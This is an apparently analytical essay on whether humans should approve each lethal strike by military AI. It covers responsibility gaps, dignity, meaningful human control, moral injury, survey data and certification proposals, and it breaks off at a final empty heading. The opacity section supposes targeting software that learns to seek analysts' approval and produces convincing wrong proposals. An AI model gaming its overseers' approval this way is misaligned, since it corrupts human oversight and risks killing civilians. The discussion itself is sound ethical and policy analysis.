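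At a special forces conference in Florida in May 2026, a moderator called AI that finds targets a possible "holy grail". Bradley replied that there would always be a human in the loop when his forces delivered violence (White and Schogol, 2026, *AI in special operations will always have ‘a human in the loop’*). He argued that the person who decides to use lethal force needs confidence that it will stay within the law of armed conflict, and that machines cannot be held accountable.

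Bradley's standard is less strict than it first sounds. SecurityWeek's *As the Pentagon Pushes for Battlefield AI, Some Military Leaders Urge Caution* reports that he could imagine a future in which AI determines what to hit, if humans are confident it will deliver violence only where they intend. He compared this confidence to that of someone throwing a stone from a sling. That confidence could come from testing a weapon thoroughly before a battle, and would not necessarily require a person to approve each target.

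Bradley's superiors had a different emphasis. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that he would reject AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Asked about Bradley's remarks for a SecurityWeek story, an unnamed Pentagon official said the department's efforts were meant to help troops identify targets more quickly and so speed up strikes. Helen Toner of CSET said in the same story that she thought the public underestimated military caution, since commanders want to avoid hitting their own side or the wrong target. In her view, some of the demand for human control comes from soldiers who want their missions to succeed.

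In Britain, the pressure to loosen control came from Al Carns, the armed forces minister and a former Marine. He told the Financial Times in late May, "I always say there must be a human in the loop," but added that forces must be able to remove that person when required, because "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quoted only the remark about adversaries, which made Carns and Bradley seem further apart than they are. Both want a human in the loop as the normal arrangement, but Carns would allow exceptions, whereas Bradley said "always".

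Carns maintained that his view was consistent with British policy, which requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. Knighton repeated that phrase in June and promised clear human accountability for any use of lethal force. He also warned that Britain's adversaries did not share its ethical limits, but he concluded that the West should control access to its best models and stay ahead in developing them.

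Work had expected the same behaviour from adversaries in 2015 and welcomed it. He argued that authoritarian governments distrust their own people and so would drift towards complete automation, and that American forces would beat them by combining machines with trusted, inventive soldiers. Carns, by contrast, assumes that an enemy who removes the human gains an advantage that Britain may have to match. Carns's argument holds only if the delay caused by human approval does more harm than the mistakes it prevents would do, and he offered no evidence for this in his remarks.

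## The ethical case for a human decision to kill

The dispute over Carns's exceptions is about results, but many ethicists believe that a person should decide to kill even where a machine would make fewer mistakes. Suppose officers who choose targets themselves hit the wrong people in 40 of every 1,000 strikes, and an autonomous drone would in only 10. Anyone who still prefers the officers needs a reason other than accuracy. The usual reasons are that somebody must answer for each death, that a human life deserves another human's consideration, and that people can choose not to kill even when the rules allow it.

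### Who answers for the death

The argument about responsibility began in 2004 with *The responsibility gap*, Matthias's paper on learning machines in general. It starts from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and are free to choose between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary product passes control to the user through instructions that explain what to expect. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

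A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagined a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody has enough control over a machine's action to take responsibility for it. Some of these machines learn by trial and error, so they make errors that even a better programmer could not have removed.

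Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
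2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for what a truly autonomous weapon does, because such a weapon can make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled.
3. The commander cannot either, because orders influence the weapon's choices without determining them.
4. The weapon cannot, because holding something responsible implies that it could be punished, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished.
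5. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defended the first step as the least that soldiers owe their enemies. He wrote that killing people without anyone being answerable treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control but are too young to be blamed. He thought the weapons of 2007 had not reached that point and were still like long-range artillery, whose users accept the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place.

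One objection is that commanders answer for the weapons they deploy, however sophisticated. Schieman, replying to Sparrow, argues that an autonomous weapon is a tool that deserves neither praise nor blame, and that our ordinary moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame for a wrongful killing. Australian military doctrine, which Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) cite in *Meaningful Human Command*, also supports the objection because it lists responsibility, authority and accountability as things a commander has. Hepworth and colleagues would extend mission command to highly autonomous machines, with the commander setting the purpose and the acceptable risk.

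Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the commander could have foreseen. If the strike cell's commander sends autonomous drones into the farming valley, they might kill the wrong people in at least three ways.

In the first case, tests had shown that the drones mistake irrigation pipes for mortars in one attack out of 50. The commander cannot know which attack will go wrong but should expect about four mistakes in 200 attacks. The commander chose to accept that risk and can fairly be asked to justify the choice.

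In the second case, nobody had tested the drones near farms. The mistake was a surprise only because the commander, or whoever approved the drones for use, had failed to find out something they should have known.

In the third case, engineers have tested the drones thoroughly, on farms and elsewhere, and found no such problem. A drone then attacks men with their hands raised, and nobody can work out why. The army can still require the commander to explain the decision to deploy the drones, and it can compensate the families. But a war crime conviction would punish the commander for bad luck, because the commander took every precaution a careful officer would.

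The objection therefore fails only in the third case, and only partly. Matthias noted that calling people responsible can mean either that they should be able to explain themselves or that they deserve reactions such as resentment and censure. The third commander is responsible only in the first sense. Human soldiers can also do terrible things that a careful commander could not have foreseen, but then the soldier is to blame, whereas there may be nobody to blame when a drone does them.

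How much this matters depends on how common the third case is. Sparrow accepted that accidents happen in war, but objected to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. A weapon whose errors nearly all follow patterns found in testing could pass that standard. A weapon that keeps learning in the field would be less likely to pass, since the tests would have been run on an earlier version. An army could freeze the software before deployment, but that would not remove every surprise because, as Matthias pointed out, engineers can test a neural network's behaviour but cannot inspect it directly to see what it has learned.

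Requiring a person to approve each attack seems to fill the responsibility gap, and Sparrow agreed that it would for a time. But he also described a fighter pilot whose computer labels other aircraft as friend or foe. If the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft because the label was wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is to blame. The strike cell's commander depends on software in a similar way. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, his written evidence to a British parliamentary committee, Enemark argues that it must be fair to blame someone, not just possible. An officer who could neither understand the system nor intervene would be a scapegoat, or what some critics call a "moral crumple zone". The responsibility argument therefore supports human approval only if the approver knows enough to be blamed fairly.

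### Whether a machine may weigh a life

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, and the philosopher Peter Asaro were concerned not only with responsibility, which is mostly a question for after the attack, but also with what the victim is owed beforehand. Their dignity argument is that nobody should be killed unless someone has considered the worth of that person's life, and that only another human can do this, because a machine can classify a person without understanding what it means for that person to die. On this view, a machine that decides to kill someone wrongs them, even if they are a lawful target and the machine has made no mistake.

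Enemark gives some support to the second premise. He argues that software may recognise the shape of a rifle without judging who is carrying it and why. He also doubts that anyone can reduce the choice to arithmetic, because a human life and a military objective have no common unit of value. Better sensors would not solve that problem. A programmer could assign a number to each, but would then have made the moral judgment, perhaps years earlier and without knowing anything about the people targeted.

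Critics reply that shells and mines do not weigh lives either. Gunners who fire into a wood may have no idea who is in it. A defender of the dignity argument can answer that someone has at least thought about attacking that wood at that time and decided that the attack is worth the deaths it may cause. Mines are harder to defend on those grounds, and Sparrow did not try to. He thought anti-personnel mines are immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies.

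These answers leave unclear how much consideration a person is owed. If someone has to consider each individual, the argument rules out much ordinary artillery fire along with autonomous weapons. If considering whoever is likely to be in a place is enough, a commander who studies a hillside and then sends an autonomous drone to search it for ten minutes may have done enough. A human in the loop does not guarantee even that much consideration, since a commander who approves a score of 0.94 in eight seconds has given the man in the truck no more thought than the gunners gave the people in the wood.

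Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, accepted that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger in some settings than its critics usually admit. He still thought that such targeting fails to respect the enemy's humanity, but the strongest version of his claim depends on seeing the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a means by which soldiers kill, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention. Similarly, societies disagree about which funeral customs show respect, but within each society it is possible to insult the dead.

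The people at risk may care more about surviving than about whether a human makes the decision. A farmer who could choose between officers who make 40 wrong strikes in 1,000 and a drone that makes 10 has good reason to choose the drone. Supporters of the dignity argument might reply that a defendant in court could object to being convicted by a formula, even if it made fewer mistakes than a jury. But a defendant can answer the charge, while the target of a strike is never heard, whoever makes the decision. The comparison therefore does little to justify 30 more wrong strikes in every 1,000.

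The farmer's objection has less force when the human can only veto the machine's proposals, because a veto can't add wrong strikes. In the earlier example with the more accurate software, the reviewer prevented six wrong strikes per 1,000 proposals but also rejected about 50 valid targets. The reviewer protects people like the farmer, but the rejected targets can go on to attack others, such as the villagers shelled by the mortar team. Someone who defends the veto on grounds of dignity has to explain why the villagers should suffer that harm.

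### Mercy and refusal

People sometimes spare an enemy they are allowed to kill. They also disobey orders, and Enemark observes that this has occasionally served a greater good and required moral courage. The argument from restraint is that acting well in war sometimes means killing fewer people than the rules or orders allow, and that a machine cannot choose to do this out of compassion. An armed force that takes people out of the decision therefore loses a restraint on killing.

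Suppose the strike cell's software finds a member of the mortar team asleep in an orchard, far from his unit. He is a valid target, but the commander decides to leave him alone. Refusal can also matter on a larger scale, because a government that wants to fire on a crowd of protesters needs soldiers willing to do it and may not find enough.

But people also kill from fear and revenge. Enemark acknowledges that these emotions often drive atrocities and that a machine would not feel them, which is one reason the roboticist Ronald Arkin has claimed that machines could behave better than soldiers. Programmers could even build in some mercy, for example with a rule against attacking anyone who is asleep, which would protect the man in the orchard as well as a compassionate commander does.

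Enemark replies that people who favour machines compare them with the worst that people have done instead of with how well people could behave. By that standard, worse conduct by soldiers would make worse machines acceptable. He also reports a fear that machines could speed up fighting so much that wars escalate more easily, which could outweigh any improvement in individual attacks, though he concedes that such predictions are hard to substantiate. His point about how well people could behave is also of limited help to people living near a war today, who have to deal with soldiers as they are.

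A more practical answer is to let the commander veto the software's proposals but not add to them. The commander could then spare the man in the orchard, but could not pick out someone else's brother for revenge. Anger might still lead the commander to approve a doubtful proposal. Mercy also depends on what the commander sees, and a score does not show that a man is asleep.

### Tracking and tracing

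In each of these arguments, a person's approval counts for little if that person doesn't understand what is happening. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made this requirement more precise by proposing two conditions for meaningful human control. Both apply to the whole system, including its people and software. Santoni de Sio (2021) returned to meaningful human control in a paper on Matthias's responsibility gap.

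The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. If the commander's reason for striking is to stop mortar crews, the strikes should stop when the men in the truck turn out to be farmers. The *tracing* condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and accept that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

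The strike cell could meet or fail these conditions in several ways.

| How the cell works | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The commander has time, sees both drones' footage and knows when the scores mislead | Met at the farm, because the footage of the pipes stops the strike | Met by the commander |
| The commander sees only the score and has eight seconds | Not met at the farm, because nothing about the pipes reaches the commander | Not met by the commander; perhaps met by whoever set up the procedure |
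| Autonomous drones hunt mortars throughout the farming valley | Not met if the drones can't tell pipes from mortars | Met only if someone who sent them understood that danger |
| Autonomous drones attack only radar transmitters, in an area that staff have found to be empty of people | Met while the area stays empty | Met if the officer who sent them understands the drones and the area |

The case in the second row may fail both conditions even though a human is in the loop, and the case in the last row may meet both without human approval at the moment of attack. Tracking and tracing therefore support a rule that someone must understand what the system will do in the place where it is used, rather than a universal rule that someone must approve every strike. In a farming valley, that understanding may well require approval of each strike.

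Even the case in the last row is fragile. Enemark warns that the Harpy drone, though confined to a set time and area, apparently has no means of calling off an attack if people unexpectedly come near the radar. If a repair crew arrived after the staff's last check, the weapon could not respond to that relevant fact.

It is easier to show that a system fails the conditions than that it meets them. The designer, the commander and the government may have conflicting reasons, and it is not obvious whose the system should track. There is also no agreed test of how well an officer has to understand the software. An officer who knows its overall error rate but not that it confuses pipes with mortars probably doesn't understand it well enough to be responsible for the farm strike.

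### The effect on the operator

Approving a strike can also cause moral injury, which is lasting damage to someone's conscience after they do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. Its symptoms include guilt, shame and loss of trust, whereas post-traumatic stress disorder has more to do with fear. Some writers expect autonomous weapons to spare soldiers this burden. Scharre, for example, wrote that fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury if machines did the killing, though he also worried about how handing over that burden would affect people.

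Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, doubts that removing the human decision would remove the injury. *Conscientious Centaurs* argues that people who work closely with a machine may become morally enmeshed with it, meaning that they feel responsible even for its actions that they did not choose. In the strike cell, an operator who launched an autonomous drone might feel guilty about the farmers it killed, although the drone selected the truck.

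Alexander draws partly on the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who saw a person and a tool as a combined actor. In Latour's example, a chimpanzee uses a stick to get a banana, and he would say the two reach it together. Alexander sees something similar in the US Marines' creed, in which a Marine and a rifle "become part of each other". He also points to bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan. Some named their robots and held funeral-like ceremonies for destroyed ones, and in rare cases soldiers risked their lives to protect a robot.

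Another part of his case concerns moral luck, which arises when people are judged for something partly beyond their control. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a truck driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people should not blame him, but they would think it strange if he felt no regret. The operator of an autonomous weapon could be in the same position after an attack that nobody could have foreseen. If so, the operator's feelings of guilt do not fill Sparrow's responsibility gap, because the victims' families still could not justly blame the operator.

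Alexander describes his article as a theoretical exploration, and there is little direct evidence to test it. The nearest comparison is with drone crews. He cites one study that found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, and a review of other studies that found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. Physical distance evidently does not guarantee protection from psychological harm. But drone crews still make the decisions themselves, so these studies cannot show how people would feel if a machine decided instead.

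The drone studies could count against keeping a person in the loop, since they suggest that deciding to kill can harm operators even from thousands of miles away. Enmeshment is a reason to expect that people on the loop or out of it would also be harmed, but not that they would be harmed more than people in it. The worst arrangement may be one that gives operators responsibility without real control. Alexander quotes the military ethicist Jai Galliott, who suggests that operators could suffer moral injury if a system limits their ability to ensure an attack is just. The commander who has eight seconds and a score to decide with would be at risk of this injury.

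### What the public will accept

Ethicists often appeal to the intuition that machines should not decide who dies. To find out how far the public shares it, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, analysed a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. The polling company Ipsos conducted the survey online between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Three uses were non-lethal, such as finding enemy supply routes in satellite images. The table below shows the other three, along with average agreement, also on a seven-point scale, with the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

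| Country | Identify targets for future air strikes | Suggest attack options during combat | Destroy enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
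| France | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The fully autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, which supports the view that people care about human control over killing. But its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in Britain, even though the same populations agreed strongly that machines should never make decisions to kill.

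The survey's wording may explain part of this contradiction, because it described a defence system that destroys "enemy units on the battlefield" and did not mention civilians or mistakes. Jungherr and colleagues expect that principled objections would have mattered more for an offensive weapon. People can also easily agree with a general principle without applying it to a particular case that sounds useful.

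People's opinions of AI in general predicted their answers better than their principles about autonomous weapons did. Respondents who were one standard deviation more convinced that AI benefits society rated the autonomous system 0.74 points higher. Those who were one standard deviation more opposed to lethal autonomy on principle rated it only 0.17 points lower, and across all six uses such opposition was almost unrelated to ratings. These are correlations from a single survey, so they do not show that enthusiasm for AI causes support for autonomous weapons.

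The averages may overstate acceptance, because they leave out people who gave no rating, and people with stronger objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to give none. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. Differences between countries are also approximate, since people in different countries may use the scale differently.

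The results suggest that a government would meet less public resistance to software that helps officers choose targets than to a weapon that needs no officer. They are much weaker evidence of whether using either is right. Sparrow's objection that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a weapon's killings would still apply if a majority approved of the weapon. The survey also did not include a choice between a human and a more accurate machine, so it cannot show whether people would accept more wrongful deaths to keep a person in charge.

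Public opinion matters more to the dignity argument if Sparrow is right that respect depends partly on convention, because what people find degrading would then be evidence of what is disrespectful. But the most relevant opinions would be those of the people the weapon might kill. The survey did not cover Ukraine or other active war zones, and it asked respondents about a weapon aimed at an enemy rather than at themselves.

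## Two arguments against relying on human approval at the moment of attack

The ethical arguments support human approval only if the person who gives it understands the strike and could stop it. Two groups of critics doubt that this is usually so, and think approval seconds before an attack is a weak safeguard. One group wants people to make the important decisions earlier and leave the last moment largely to the machine. The other wants to slow down, redesign or forbid systems that people control only in name.

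Some of these doubts appear in military publications. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, published an argument that American plans for AI in war rest on unrealistic assumptions about how people will think and work with it. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that having a human in the loop sometimes works worse than having none.

### The white van

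Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues for earlier human judgment in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He accepts that human oversight can work as a backstop in traffic management or routine policing, where people can see errors, revisit decisions and tolerate some delay, but in combat they often can't do these things.

In Santoro's example, soldiers have intelligence linking a threat to a white van, with few other details. They then see a white van, which may be harmless or full of explosives. The colour is almost no help in deciding which, so they look at how the van moves, the time of day, how close it is to known threats and whether its behaviour is unusual for the area. Defenders of human approval say nobody can write that kind of judgment into software. Santoro replies that if the cues are regular enough to guide a person, engineers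 can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, he argues, the operator is relying on intuition, which stress and fatigue distort.

Another argument for keeping a human operator is that every battle is different, so no set of training examples will cover the next one. Santoro replies that if a situation is too strange for a model trained on extensive data to handle, one person under time pressure probably can't handle it either.

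He adds that any way of deciding about vans will sometimes let a bomb through and sometimes kill innocent people, and that reducing one error tends to increase the other. He thinks leaders should settle the balance in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, instead of leaving it to whoever is on duty.

The costs used earlier for the strike cell show how that could work. Let q be the probability that the van is a valid target, M the gain from hitting a valid target and W the cost of a wrong strike. A strike does more good than harm on average if

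q × M > (1 − q) × W, which is the same as q > W / (W + M).

If leaders set W at 20 times M, the system should fire only when its confidence is above about 95%. If they set W at 5 times M, the threshold falls to about 83%. Choosing between those figures is a moral and political decision, but software can then apply the chosen threshold to every van in the same way.

In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021) divide the work similarly. Machines would list the options and the possible results of each, and estimate the probability of each result, with occasional human help. Commanders would say how much each result is worth. A commander might give 1,000 points for sinking an enemy aircraft carrier and subtract 500 for losing a fighter jet. Sinking two carriers and losing two jets then scores the same as sinking one carrier and losing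 no jets, so a commander who strongly prefers one of those outcomes has chosen the wrong numbers. Commanders could enter the numbers beforehand so that the system can act at machine speed.

Santoro would still have people watch the system in use, but for signs that it was failing in general rather than to second-guess each strike. The soldiers who switched off Maven's algorithms during an exercise did this. He would also hold engineers and procurement officers to the military's existing distinctions between mistake, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. An engineer who ignored a known fault would be more culpable than one who followed the rules in good faith. Whoever sent untested drones into the farming valley could then be held responsible, but the responsibility gap would remain in cases where nobody could have foreseen the error.

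### Machines without fear

The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the more ambitious argument that machines could behave better than soldiers. A soldier at a checkpoint who waits to see what an approaching van does may die, so fear pushes him to shoot early. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can let the van come closer. It can also combine information from several sensors faster than a person can. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that compares each intended attack with the law of war and the rules of engagement and blocks any that would break them.

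The point about waiting is a good one, but it supports taking the soldier away from the checkpoint more than taking a person out of the decision. An officer who controls the robot from ten miles away is also in no danger from the van, and can wait just as long if the radio link holds. The governor depends on correct identification. A rule against attacking farmers would not have stopped the strike on the irrigation crew, because the software had classified them as a mortar team.

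### Certifying the weapon instead of supervising each shot

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, called meaningful human control an "illusory concept" in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). She proposed "meaningful human certification" instead and used two accidents to explain why.

In 1994 American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the zone, but another controller on the same aircraft was talking to the F-15s and did not know this. One investigation found 130 human errors. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards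 away, and reviewers had not noticed that the coordinates were wrong.

The warehouse was a fixed target, which planners had days or weeks to study. For such targets, Cummings argued, a Tomahawk cruise missile is already more accurate than a pilot, and the human decision that matters is approving the target beforehand. The helicopters were moving and unidentified. In 2019 she thought people still had to identify targets like these, because image-recognition software could fail to recognize even a bus lying on its side, and objects on a battlefield are often in odd positions.

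She proposed two certificates. In the first, a senior official would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. The second, based on testing, would certify that the weapon is more likely than a human to identify and attack such targets. She believed armed forces would be obliged to use any weapon that passed. She also wanted to end the indemnity that protects American weapons manufacturers when their products cause accidents on the battlefield.

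Cummings admitted that nobody knew how to award the certificate for the weapon, because engineers could not predict when the software would misidentify something. In practice, a strict certification rule would ban such weapons until one could pass the test. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), she recommends physical test ranges and shared test procedures, because experience with self-driving cars shows that real-world testing is needed to find hidden faults. She is stricter about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), she called for a prohibition until developers can predict when such models will make things up. Much of her evidence concerned GPT-4, released in 2023, so the failure rates she cited are out of date, but her demand for predictability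 doesn't depend on them.

### What a person at the end can add

Santoro's argument applies to an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses". It doesn't cover an analyst who can also see the second drone's footage, or who hears from a patrol that the van belongs to the local baker. Engineers could connect the second drone to the software, but they can't plan for every useful thing somebody might say over the radio. Santoro doesn't measure how often operators know something the system doesn't. He has shown that their approval adds little when they know nothing extra, but that is as much a reason to give them another source of information as it is to stop asking for their approval.

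In his answer about novelty, he also expects too much of the operator, who doesn't have to work out what a strange van is. It may be enough to notice that the situation is strange and hold fire. Software can hold fire when its confidence is low, but Cummings reports that image recognition very commonly gives a wrong label with high confidence. A van with ribbons on its bonnet might be fifth in a line of hooting cars, and software trained on no examples of weddings might rate it 0.97, above the 95% threshold. Many people would recognise a wedding, but some wouldn't under pressure, as the F-15 pilots' mistake suggests, so a test with real operators is needed to find out how much this ability helps.

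Leaders also can't fix the balance of errors in advance as completely as Santoro suggests, because the costs change with the situation. Beside a crowded market, W might be 100 times M, and the system should then be 99% sure. If the van is heading for a field hospital, stopping it might be worth four times as much as usual, and with W unchanged the threshold falls from 95% to 83%. Leaders can write rules for markets and hospitals, but they can't list every fact that might matter, such as the ceasefire talks that gave the strike cell's commander a reason to spare the ammunition truck. DeWees and colleagues partly allow for this by insisting that commanders remain able to adjust the values.

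It still makes sense for leaders to decide in advance how much weight to give a civilian's life, so that it doesn't vary with an operator's mood. But a person who has time and a separate source of information may be able to apply that weight to the facts of a particular attack better than a rule written a year earlier.

Certification is similarly difficult when the facts are contested. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed an Iraqi plant that had a sign in English identifying it as a baby milk factory. American officials said the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons. Cummings uses the case to show how much judgment such a decision requires, and notes that people still dispute whether the target was legitimate. A test of targeting software needs a correct answer to compare the software's output with, and after more than thirty years there is no agreed answer for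 this case.

### The operator who takes the blame

The critics who call approval nominal start with the blame that falls on the person who gives it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who operate automated systems often absorb blame in a similar way, but protect the technology's reputation at their own expense.

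One of her cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One pilot raised the nose, which made the aircraft stall. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the computer accepted the readings again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, though one mentioned further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other aircraft.

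The same could happen to the commander who has eight seconds and a score of 0.94. After the farmers' deaths, an inquiry could find that the commander approved the strike. If the army then punished the commander and kept the software, the next commander would see a similar score for the next truck full of pipes. This would be unfair to the commander who was punished and would remove the pressure to fix the fault.

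Elish acknowledges that blame doesn't always shift this way. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame fell on the manufacturer. By the time the accidents became widely known, months of investigation had traced them to the machine. She examined a few famous accidents and how the public saw them, not legal liability, so her work explains how blame can shift but not how often it does.

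Her account of Flight 447 is also relevant to Cummings's proposal. Aviation rules treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set time to take over, even though people are known to handle sudden handovers badly. The accident arose from the interaction between the software and the crew, which a certificate for the software doesn't cover. A weapon that hands difficult cases to an officer would need to be tested with the officer.

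### Decisions spread across people and software

Elish's operator is blamed for more than she controls. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) considers where the rest of the control lies. She argues that military AI distributes agency, the ability to make choices and act, among people and machines, so nobody can understand the decision by looking at either separately.

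In the strike cell, an engineer chose the minimum score a vehicle needs to appear on the screen. Contractors labelled the pictures used to train the software to recognise mortars. The software ranked the truck above others, the analyst passed it on and the commander approved it. All of these steps shaped the decision to attack the truck, but only the commander's approval looks like a decision to kill.

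Bode places such arrangements on a spectrum from mostly human to mostly machine agency. She recommends that armed forces map their own practices along it, watch which way they are moving and decide where that is acceptable. A large role for the machine may be less worrying in data processing than in nominating targets. She wants people to remain able to make decisions, and doesn't conclude that those decisions no longer matter. But the spectrum has no unit of measurement, so two officers could in good faith place the same cell at different points on it. Counting the vehicles that the software excludes before anyone looks at them would be a first step towards measuring the machine's role.

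### Not knowing what the model is pursuing

The argument from opacity goes further, because it would apply even to a commander with plenty of time. In *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra*, an essay in MIT Technology Review's Italian edition, the neuroscientist Maoz (2026) argues that it is an illusion to think people can intervene in an AI-based war, because nobody fully understands how AI works inside. Maoz describes an "intention gap" between what a system calculates and what its overseer can understand before an attack.

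Suppose the strike cell's software was trained on past proposals and rewarded when analysts approved them. It might have learned to find mortar teams, or to find whatever analysts approve. Both would produce the same list in a district where the analysts are nearly always right. But if the software learned to find whatever analysts approve, it will propose more trucks full of pipes in a new district where pipes fool the analysts. Each proposal will look convincing because the training rewarded proposals that convinced analysts.

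*Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, a reply to Maoz on the forum LessWrong, objects that words such as "intention" may not describe anything real inside these models. It argues that a naval officer may fire a Tomahawk without understanding its guidance algorithm, provided she knows how the missile performs and when it fails. It concludes that armed forces should test each component of a targeting system, publish the error rates and require it to do better than the existing human process.

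Its main example is the American strike that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the 2026 war, killing more than a hundred children. According to the reply, a preliminary US investigation attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, and human analysts, lawyers and commanders had all approved the target. A simple automatic check on the age of the data might have caught the error, regardless of the model's objective. The reply assumes that AI helped select the school, but it cites confirmation only that American forces used AI tools to process intelligence during the campaign. Minab is therefore stronger evidence that human approval can fail than that AI caused the failure.

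Tests would expose the approval-seeking software if they covered several districts and used trucks whose contents the testers knew, but they might miss it if they covered only the old district. Opacity is thus most dangerous in conditions that nobody has tested. But in those conditions it is also a problem for Santoro and Cummings, since an engineer or certifier who can't tell what the model is optimising for is in no better position than the commander. The analyst watching the second drone is less affected, because recognising irrigation pipe requires no knowledge of the software.

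### Less human control, or better control?

People who agree that approval is often nominal recommend different remedies. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, a philosophical paper, concludes that governments should prohibit out-of-the-loop weapons but that some on-the-loop weapons may be acceptable under strict conditions. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues for meaningful human control by the Department of Defense. Others would slow the tempo so that the commander has ten minutes to decide instead of eight seconds.

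Dickerson (2026), in *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading*, claims that illusory oversight is worse than none because it creates confidence without control. In the earlier example, the weak analyst caught 10% of wrong proposals, which reduced wrong strikes from 100 to 90 per 1,000 proposals. If officials trusted that review enough to let the cell handle 1,200 proposals instead of 1,000, wrong strikes would rise to 108, more than the 100 without review. An increase of about 11% would cancel the benefit. The harm comes from the officials' false confidence, so they could also avoid it by measuring the catch rate and reporting it truthfully.

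Whether empty approval is a reason to abandon human control depends on why it is empty.

| Why the approval is empty | What the strike cell could change |
|---|---|
| The commander has eight seconds | Take fewer proposals, or add approvers |
| The commander sees only a score | Show the video and a separate source |
| The commander doesn't feel free to refuse | Give clear authority to refuse, and protect those who use it |
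| Nobody knows how the software behaves in this district | Test it there first, or don't use it there |

All these repairs take time, require more staff or let some targets escape. They are possible for a planned strike on a truck, but not against a rocket that arrives in seconds, when even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react. Against such a rocket, the realistic choice is between a well-tested automatic defence and no defence. This does not justify removing the commander from an attack that could be delayed by ten minutes or called off.

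The two groups of critics also agree more about early control than their language suggests. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* reports that a contributor to the early work on the phrase described it as "a set of processes and rules, rather than physical control". Testing a weapon and limiting where it may search would fit that description. Bode, too, criticises the habit of looking only at the end of the process. The two groups disagree mainly about whether approval at the end is worth repairing as well.

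### Evidence that would change minds

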